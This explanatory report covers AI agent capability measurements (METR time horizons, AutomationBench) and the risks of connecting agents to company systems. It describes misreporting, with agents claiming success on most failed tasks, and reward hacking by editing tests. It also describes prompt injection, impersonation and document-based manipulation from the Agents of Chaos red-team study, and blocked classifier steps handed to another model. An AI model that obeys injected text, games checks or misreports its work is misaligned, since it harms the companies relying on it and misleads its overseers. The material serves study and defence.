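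In the system of La Malfa and colleagues, the lead model delegates work to helpers. After each round, it reads the error log and either picks a helper, such as one that repairs syntax, or writes instructions for a new one suited to the problem. GPT-5.4's large gain came from adding the helpers, the validator and the conventional planner together, so it can't be credited to delegation alone. Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing because it already solved nearly every problem by itself. On everyday scheduling tasks, such as finding a time when several people can meet, the system made no clear difference to either model.

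Dividing the 60 invoice disputes among helpers would keep a misread email from affecting the other 59 cases. A mistake in the lead agent's instructions would still reach every helper. The employee would also have 60 separate records to read if something went wrong.

### Larger token budgets

Generating more tokens helps a model most when each token can build on the ones before. Sinha and colleagues compared step-by-step reasoning with a vote among many separate short answers, using about the same number of tokens for both. Voting barely improved on a single answer and performed far worse than reasoning.

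On formal planning tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more when the names were disguised, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens, but it solved 14 fewer tasks than with ordinary names. With o1-preview, the amount of reasoning stopped growing as problems got longer. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped it, which may have lowered the scores. The extra writing also made o1-preview expensive to run, at $42 per 100 problems compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o.

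None of these experiments varied only the reasoning budget of a current model on a fixed set of plans. The ARC-AGI-3 results come closest, because ARC Prize ran Astra at several reasoning settings. The setting mattered far less when the harness preserved the model's reasoning.

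## Measurements of how long and hard a task agents can finish

Sliding puzzles and running totals each test one ability. Researchers also give an agent tools and a whole task, and record whether it finishes. The best-known of these measurements are METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%.

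### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated as METR tests new models, uses tasks from three collections. RE-Bench contains research engineering problems in machine learning, HCAST contains a wider range of software tasks, and SWAA contains short software tasks. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded.

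METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

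METR first tries a model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set, with a limit on tokens and time.

The results for each agent are a long list of successes and failures on tasks of known length. METR fits a logistic curve to them, using the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It has the same form as the curve for GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning, with *T*<sub>50</sub> as the 50% horizon and *b* as the steepness. Setting the success rate to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

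*T*<sub>80</sub> = *T*<sub>50</sub> × 4<sup>−1/*b*</sup>.

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore depends only on *b*. A forum post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a *b* of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete 89% of ten-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

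### The series from 2019 to November 2026

METR's first paper, in March 2025, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time in the new version depends heavily on the starting year.

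| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row combines old measurements of the earliest models with new measurements of later ones. The confidence interval for the doubling time in the second row runs from 107 to 161 days, or from about 11-fold to 5-fold growth a year.

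Some of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. For models since 2023, the old set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days. On the new set, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than on the old one, while the same GPT-5 model scored 55% higher, rising from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR considers the new set better but acknowledges that it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

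| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
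| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

All but the last two figures predate March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

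The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved most of METR's tasks. Estimating the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time requires many tasks that it fails, and few remained. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. David Rein, also of METR, wrote "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", as the newsletter Understanding AI reported. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

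METR published results from a new set of tasks, including much longer ones, on November 20, 2026. The title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks in the new set that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish keeps doubling about every 3.6 months. That rate amounts to about tenfold growth a year.

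The result exceeds what Cotra, a well-informed forecaster, expected in January 2026. Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a working week. The comparison is loose because Cotra was forecasting results on the old tasks.

### What the hours mean

As with Ord's half-lives, the hours are human working time, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run for 16 hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Agents often write a program in one go where a person would build it in stages, and they need to look up less. The time horizon also doesn't measure how long people leave agents running, which depends on the work they assign and the supervision they choose.

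METR measures a batch of separate jobs by the length of one job. It counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or agents could split the work. Similarly, 60 invoice disputes that each take an employee 20 minutes would count as a 20-minute task, even though the batch takes 20 hours. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that can be understood only in light of the earlier ones.

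METR also compares agents with contractors who have never seen the project before, and it suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. Someone who knows the code might finish it much sooner, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of an experienced employee's normal work.

These figures come mostly from software tasks. METR has looked at other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Two horizons for the same model may not be comparable either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives Astra a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes without written reasoning, but that estimate is based on short questions, so the gap between it and a working week doesn't measure only the value of reasoning.

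### How far to trust the human times

METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1. It used estimates for the other 26, and these tasks matter most for the strongest models. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November set are also estimates.

According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million, not counting the cost of task design.

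*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times could affect METR's time horizon estimates. METR treats each task's time as exact, and allowing for uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many experts fail is harder than the successful experts' times suggest.

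The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. If METR used more skilled people for harder tasks, for example, its long tasks would be harder than their times imply, and progress would be faster than the measured trend. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

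METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to finish it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost linearly outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

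The best models passed through the easy stretch of task lengths between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the rapid growth after 2023 may come from the tasks rather than the models. The easy stretch can't explain the growth since early 2025, which was in tasks longer than one hour.

Other critics focus on presentation. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* objects that METR's intervals are "egregious" and that its chart hides them. In a reply, people who appear to be METR staff accept that the intervals are large and that there are too few long tasks. But they argue that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models alike, so the differences between models are generally significant even when their intervals overlap. This is a good defense of the ranking, but it doesn't resolve whether a particular model, such as Opus 4.6, can handle a 20-hour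 job.

The harness made less difference than the tasks. When METR moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the old tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both changes are well within the confidence intervals. In a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old harness, which METR takes as evidence that both were somewhat sensitive to the harness. METR compared only two general harnesses, so its results don't rule out larger gains from a harness built for a particular model, such as Astra's on ARC-AGI-3.

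### What a 50% success rate means for one task

Repeated runs in METR's data showed that a 50% success rate often reflects a mix of tasks that an agent nearly always solves and tasks that it almost never solves. For example, on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Retrying helps less when an agent can do some tasks reliably and others almost never. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions from its compiled form, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had had the same independent chance of success, Sol would have solved 96% within four. Most of its failures were therefore on tasks it could rarely or never do. OpenAI reports that Astra solved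 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, which left it with almost no tasks of that kind.

If a company knew which third of jobs agents do reliably, it could delegate only those. The time horizon doesn't identify them, because the curve accounts only for a task's length.

For work where a failure has serious consequences, even 80% reliability is too low. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extrapolating GPT-5's curve gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, but a handful of unexpected failures at that far end of the curve would change the estimate completely. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar so far.

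### Passing the check without doing the job well

An agent can pass an automatic check without doing what the task's designer intended, for instance by editing the test instead of the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual review to look for it in its runs. Several people then examine the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. Some of the tasks METR rewrote or removed for Time Horizon 1.1 had been easy to pass by reward hacking.

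These decisions matter more as models improve. Six runs on each of the 31 longest tasks make only 186 runs, so reclassifying a few can noticeably change the time horizon of a model that succeeds on nearly all shorter tasks. A hack that the reviewers miss still counts as a success.

Even when an agent passes a task without cheating, its work may still not be usable. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. In the invoice dispute, a program could confirm that the agent had issued a $1,200 credit, but it would take a person to notice that the letter to the supplier blamed the wrong warehouse.

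METR has added tasks that need judgment. In one, models design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR's staff still did not consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Few such tasks exist, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

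*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, had a similar result. It found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, so these fields are well suited to reinforcement learning. The speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

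### Results on work that people actually assigned

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often coding agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes gives the main figures in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
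| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents over these months, so the rise doesn't measure capability alone. The figures understate progress if researchers assigned harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to pick jobs that suit agents.

Success rates also varied widely with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

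Fitting METR's curve to the table gives rough horizons. If the middles of the two bands are taken as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, from about 50 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16. These estimates are uncertain because each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% horizons are far below the lengths in the table. But they suggest that METR's expectation of similar growth at every level of reliability may not hold for everyday work.

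*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's report and similar data from Google to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do. Naam estimates METR-style horizons for the same models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many tests. At 80% success, these estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. According to Faisal, Naam's internal horizons are an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

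The gap is real, but its size is uncertain. The long horizons in Naam's comparison were converted from another index, not measured by METR. The hours may not be comparable either. If OpenAI's estimates of human effort assume a researcher who knows the project, a task estimated at two hours could take one of METR's outside contractors far longer. Some assigned tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. METR's tasks go through quality checks, while a researcher's request may rest on a mistaken idea. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length.

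METR had already warned that its tasks were cleaner than real work and that agents did worse on messier ones, so Naam's comparison mainly adds an estimate of how much worse. It is a stronger objection to forecasters who treat METR's time horizon as the length of job a company could hand to an agent.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard the organization expects of an employee. The tasks all came from this one small research organization, but the six models included the two with the highest scores on its own capabilities index. A high rank across many benchmarks evidently doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept.

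### Operating a desktop computer

OSWorld 2.0 measures how well agents use ordinary computer programs. The results here are for a subset of its tasks that works without an internet connection. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. Unlike METR's hours, these minutes are the agent's own working time, which OpenAI estimated by simulating the delays.

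The score gives partial credit, so 72.6% is not the share of tasks that Astra finished. An agent could reach it by completing nearly three-quarters of the tasks and getting no credit for the rest, or by leaving every task about a quarter undone. The first agent would save an employee most of the work, but the second might save very little, because someone would have to find and finish the missing part of each task. A half-finished job can also do more harm than one never started, as when an agent issues a credit but never tells the supplier, and still earn a higher score.

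How long an agent takes affects how people supervise it. A person can watch an agent for two minutes, but few will watch for 40. When Sol took 75 minutes, an employee might have started a task before a meeting and checked the result afterwards. Astra is faster, so the same employee has almost twice as many results to check in the same time.

### Ability under full permission

METR gives its agents everything they need for a task and lets them work until they finish or reach a limit on tokens or time. No employee reads the plan, approves a step or takes over when something goes wrong. A time horizon therefore estimates how autonomously a model could work if people let it.

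A company could use the horizon to judge whether removing an approval is likely to result in many failed jobs, but it would need other evidence to judge how much damage those failures would do. In a pass-or-fail test, an agent that stops and reports that it can't find the delivery record gets the same zero as one that credits the wrong supplier. The accounts department could stop requiring approvals for the first agent at little risk, since its failures only return the work to the employee.

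These tests also leave out the help people normally give agents. OpenAI counts only the tasks that agents finish alone, so a job that needed a single correction from a researcher does not count toward the 35%. An agent with a modest horizon may do most of the work on long jobs if someone checks it at the right moments. METR's runs are fully autonomous, so they don't measure how much longer those jobs could be with one or two checks.

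## What connecting an agent to company systems adds

METR's test tasks are self-contained, so an agent's failure doesn't affect anyone else's work. In a company, an agent works on records that colleagues, customers and other programs also rely on. Access to those records lets the agent learn more about the business and lets its mistakes spread further, although it doesn't make the model itself more capable.

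### How a company links an agent to its systems

A connector is a tool or set of tools that links an agent to one outside system, often through MCP. Most connectors pass requests to the system's API, the interface other programs use to get data from it or make changes. A connector for the accounting system might include tools to find an invoice, list payments, issue a credit and edit a supplier's details.

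Companies can get many connectors ready-made. Zapier's *Introducing AutomationBench* reports more than 9,000 app integrations on the company's office automation platform, and over 140,000 private ones that businesses have built for their own systems. Employees can also set up agents without a developer. In Google's Workspace Studio, they describe an automation in plain language and get an agent that works across Gmail, Docs, Sheets and Drive and connects to outside products such as Salesforce and Jira, according to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play*.

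Each system exposes something different.

| System | What an agent can read there | What an agent can change there |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Messages from staff, customers and strangers | What the company has told people |
| Chat | Colleagues' discussions | What colleagues believe and do next |
| Shared files | Policies, contracts, spreadsheets | The documents other people work from |
| Customer records | Contacts, deals, complaints | Which deals count as won and who gets a reply |
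| Accounting | Invoices, payments, bank details | What the company owes and is owed |
| Code | Programs, settings, sometimes passwords | How the company's software behaves |

Every request to the ledger must come from an account. In one arrangement, the employee signs in and approves the connection, and the accounting system issues an access token, a string of characters that the harness sends instead of a password. The ledger then treats the agent's requests as the employee's. The agent can do whatever the token allows, within the employee's own rights, and the ledger's log may show the employee's name beside a credit they never saw.

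In the other arrangement, an administrator creates a separate account for the agent. The agent's changes then appear in the log separately from the employee's, and the administrator can suspend the agent without locking anyone out. Google Cloud promotes this approach for its own products, which include an identity, a registry and a gateway for agents so that a company can trace and manage them.

A separate account creates a different problem. For example, an agent might have access to the payroll because the finance director needs it, but also accept messages from a junior employee. Unless something checks who is asking, the junior employee can read the payroll through the agent. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

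A token or account also has a scope, which determines the kinds of request the system will accept. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses read-only access to a Google Calendar as an example of a narrow scope. By contrast, OpenClaw, an open-source harness, can by default reach every file, password and service on the personal computer where it runs. Scopes usually describe kinds of action, not the reasons for them. An accounting system can cap the size of a credit, but it can't check that the warehouse shipped only 30 parts.

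The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists permissions first among the risks specific to agents. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, says it released this joint guidance on May 1 with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*, the guidance warns that anyone who takes over an agent with broad access inherits its "excessive privileges". In its notice on the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organizations to introduce agents in stages, limit them to low-risk tasks and strictly control privileges.

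The last part of the link is the log. The harness can record every tool call, and most business systems keep their own record of changes. To find out why an agent issued a credit, an auditor has to match the ledger entry to a tool call, and the call to the email the model had just read. In further advice in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested logging both actions and outcomes, raising alerts about unusual behavior, and having a way to interrupt or halt an agent. A log helps people find and repair a mistake, but it prevents one only if a person or program reads it in time to act.

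### Software with an employee's access

Much office work consists of reading something in one system and changing something in another, which is a good reason to connect an agent to both. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one such task from AutomationBench, a test that uses simulated companies. The agent learns that the company has closed a deal with Meridian Corp, and it must mark the deal as won and notify the right team. The customer records contain three companies with similar names. The rule for choosing the team is in an email, while the customer's tier and the exchange rate are in spreadsheets that also contain outdated rows. A critical complaint is still open under the parent company, so the agent must also notify a second team.

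An agent's mistakes can also spread through the systems it is connected to. The deal is worth €120,000, which is $156,000 at the newest exchange rate in the spreadsheet and $132,000 at an older one. An agent that read the wrong row would send executives a figure $24,000 too low, and nothing in the message would give them a reason to doubt it.

An employee with the same logins could make the same mistake. An agent differs partly because it works faster. Companies often give employees more access than they need, because narrowing it takes work and most people never open files that don't concern them. An agent looking for a delivery record, however, may open whatever its search returns. According to the joint guidance quoted by ITPro, governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively to autonomous AI agents".

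The number of actions an agent takes also makes it harder to supervise. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) reports that three leading models averaged between 30 and 44 tool calls per task in tests run in April. At 30 calls each, the accounts department's 60 invoice disputes would take 1,800 calls, and several copies of the agent could work on them at the same time.

An agent can also start work without being asked. Zapier's own agents watch for events such as a new message and then act, according to the AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents*. If new emails trigger an agent, a stranger can start a run by sending one. By default, OpenClaw wakes its agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist.

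An agent's background work can continue after it is no longer needed. When someone asked one of the agents in "Agents of Chaos" to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch the file, it started two programs with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!" Two agents told to answer each other's messages kept doing so for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, which would cost about $3 even at the $50 per million that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra's output, but agents that issued credits or edited files for nine days could do far more damage.

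### Instructions hidden in the data

A model receives the user's request and the results of its tool calls as one body of text. The harness marks which part is which, but the model still has to determine which instructions to follow. In a prompt injection, someone places an instruction in material the agent will read, hoping the model will follow it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email with hidden prompts that cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

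Suppose the supplier's message about the disputed invoice contains a line, in white text on a white background, telling the agent that a manager has approved a full credit of $4,800. The employee would not see the line, but the agent's email tool might return it with the rest of the message. If the agent acts on it, the supplier has changed the company's ledger without having a login to it. In the text-only version of the dispute, the message could have influenced the ledger only by convincing the employee.

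Some instructions in emails are legitimate, so telling the model to ignore them all would not solve the problem. In the Meridian task, the routing rule is in the inbox, and an agent that ignored it would fail. Shepard and Salimans noticed that following such a policy looks much like obeying a prompt injection, so their prompts refer explicitly to the policy documents, which a real employee might well forget to do.

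The danger is greatest when one agent can access sensitive data, reads untrusted content and can send messages outside the company. Mallesons' *Agentic AI rogue agents real liability*, a law firm's commentary, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A malicious email can get such an agent to send confidential material to the attacker. If any of the three is missing, this theft fails, although an injected instruction could still lead the agent to delete or alter something in the company's systems.

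Connected agents also benefit from people's trust in internal sources. A colleague is less likely to question a message from the accounts department's address than one from a stranger. Other software does not check whether the agent's entries are justified, so once the agent has entered a credit, the program that prepares the month-end accounts will include it, possibly without anyone looking at the warehouse email again.

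### Counting the paths

An agent connected to several company systems can use what it reads in one to decide what to change in another. Suppose a company has six agents, each confined to one of the six systems in the table. Each agent can use what it reads in its system to decide what to change there, so there are six paths from reading to writing. If the company replaces the six agents with one connected to all six systems, anything it reads in one system can lead to a change in any of them. That makes 6 × 6 = 36 paths, of which 30 cross from one system to another.

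If a company has *n* systems, separate agents for each one have *n* paths in total, while one agent connected to all of them has *n*<sup>2</sup>, of which *n*(*n* − 1) run between different systems. Connecting a seventh system to that agent would therefore add 13 paths, raising the total from 36 to 49.

Administrators can reduce the number of paths by granting read and write access separately. An agent that can read *r* systems and write to *w* of them has *r* × *w* paths. If the accounts agent can read all six systems but write only to email and accounting, it has 12 paths, 10 of which connect different systems. It can still settle the supplier's dispute, but it can no longer directly change the company's code or customer records.

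The count weights all paths equally, although a path from chat to a shared file matters less than one from email to a supplier's bank details. One of the most dangerous paths lies entirely within email. An agent with access only to a mailbox can read private messages, receive text from strangers and send mail, so it already has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

The count of paths also ignores links outside the agent. Six separate agents can influence each other if one sends an email that another reads, or if an employee copies text between them. Business systems often exchange data automatically, so an agent with write access to one may effectively have write access to another. The number of paths also doesn't show how often an agent takes a wrong one. An employee with six logins has the same 36 paths, and most employees never cause a serious incident. Researchers can only get evidence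 of what agents do with this access by letting them use it.

### Trials in simulated companies

In December 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere released TheAgentCompany, which simulated a software firm with its own file store, code repository and chat. In the initial results, the best agent completed 24% of the tasks. In 2025, Salesforce researchers published CRMArena-Pro, which tests sales and service work on customer records. Leading agents succeeded on about 58% of tasks that took a single exchange, but about 35% when they had to get more details through conversation. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

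AutomationBench is a more recent and larger test. Shepard and Salimans, who work at Zapier, simulated 47 applications with about 500 operations in total. The tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. An agent gets one request and two tools, one to search the documentation for operations that might help and one to carry them out. The agent can't ask questions and must stop after 50 steps, although it rarely reaches that limit.

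Software then checks the final state of the simulated company. It looks for wrong changes as well as the right ones, so an agent can't pass by emailing everyone. A task counts as passed only if every check succeeds. The table combines scores from the April paper with later scores that OpenAI published alongside GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.6% |
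| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% |

The figure for Fable 5.1 includes work done by another model. According to Zapier, Fable's safety classifier blocked steps in about 40% of the tasks, and Opus 5 carried out those steps.

Newer models have completed more of the tasks. By early December 2026, the best scores in the six areas ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations. GPT-6.2 Astra led in human resources, and versions of Gemini 4 led in the other five areas. A model that matched the best score in every area would have completed about 58% of the tasks overall, so no model in that ranking can have done better than that.

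The April scores were low partly because Shepard and Salimans designed the tasks to be hard. They used AI models to generate tasks from customers' workflows, then made the easy ones harder by adding irrelevant data, misleading names and conflicting rules. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%. The benchmark therefore measures progress on difficult office work, not the share of ordinary jobs that an agent could do.

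Whether an agent reports its failures matters as much for autonomy as how often it fails. Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. If Opus also reported success on every task it got right, it reported success on about 75% of all tasks, and only 13% of those reports were true. An employee who read only the final message would have learned very little about whether the task had succeeded. Shepard and Salimans give no comparable figures for current models.

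Models partly succeeded much more often than Zapier's strict scores show. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran Zapier's private tasks and measured the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking a guardrail, such as a ban on notifying the wrong team. Claude Fable 5 scored 48.6% in July on this measure, compared with 17.4% under Zapier's stricter rule.

In *AutomationBench-AA*, Artificial Analysis also reports the share of objectives that a model completes regardless of violations. Gemini 4 Neon scores about 94% on that measure but 79.3% when violations count against it. The most capable agents can therefore do nearly everything a task requires and still make a forbidden change. However, avoiding violations is a poor goal by itself. Gemma 3 12B, a small older model, is among the models with the fewest violations, but it probably broke no rules because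 it did so little.

### Why agents fail at office tasks

*AutomationBench* mentions common causes of failure, such as giving up after one unsuccessful search or processing only part of a list. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tried to sort such failures into levels. They gave agents 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online retailer of computer parts. The agents had connectors to the retailer's databases of customers, orders, products and support tickets, and no limit on tool calls. A language model graded the results against detailed criteria written by people. In December 2025, the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks.

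Ritchie and colleagues sorted the abilities agents need into five levels: using tools, planning, adapting, staying grounded in the facts, and common sense. Weaker models failed mostly at the first two. Nova 1 Pro, for example, looked for customers in the "gold" loyalty tier by entering "gold" as a customer number. Mid-ranked models could plan but did not adapt. Several searched for products by "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database spelled the name "VortexLabs", and told the customer that the shop didn't stock the brand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as a possible error and searched again.

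The strongest models failed mainly on common sense. One customer asked for a graphics card under $900 and added that "my name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim". GPT-5 treated this as a request to change the name on the account, when the customer was only saying who she was. That misunderstanding would produce an odd reply in a chat without tools, but an agent with write access to customer records could act on it and create a false entry.

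The levels describe failures in one simulated company, not a law of how models develop. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities overlap and that even strong models sometimes get basic tool calls wrong. Still, their examples suggest that an agent's errors become harder to notice as the agent improves, because a malformed search usually returns an error or nothing, while a plausible but unwanted change looks like ordinary work.

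### Agents of Chaos

Neither of these tests includes a person who tries to mislead the agent. In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues put six OpenClaw agents on two servers of the chat service Discord and invited AI researchers to try to break them. Twenty took part over two weeks. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and their own virtual computers, with unrestricted permission to run commands on them, and they could rewrite their own instructions.

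Each agent had an owner, but many obeyed other people too. A researcher who was not the owner told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine messages. Another agent refused to reveal the social security number in an email, then supplied it when the researcher asked for the whole email instead. The refusal depended on how the request sounded and did not limit the agent's access to the mailbox. These are examples of the confused deputy problem, in which a program is led to use its access on behalf of someone who lacks it.

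Identity checks failed in a similar way. When a researcher took the owner's display name in an existing channel, Ash noticed that the researcher's user number had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier attempt there, accepted the impostor as its owner, and deleted its own memory and instruction files on request. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user number into the agent's instructions. A stronger fix would be for the harness to check the number before passing the message to the model.

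The most elaborate attack used a shared document. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. On one of these holidays, Ash emailed another agent to try to make it shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and passed the link to another agent. The researcher could keep influencing Ash's actions in email and chat by editing a file that neither the owner nor the harness controlled.

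After the two weeks, a researcher posing as the owner told Ash that a fictional man was planning violence and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed its whole contact list. Within minutes, several participants wrote to ask about the message, even though everyone involved knew that people were trying to manipulate the agents.

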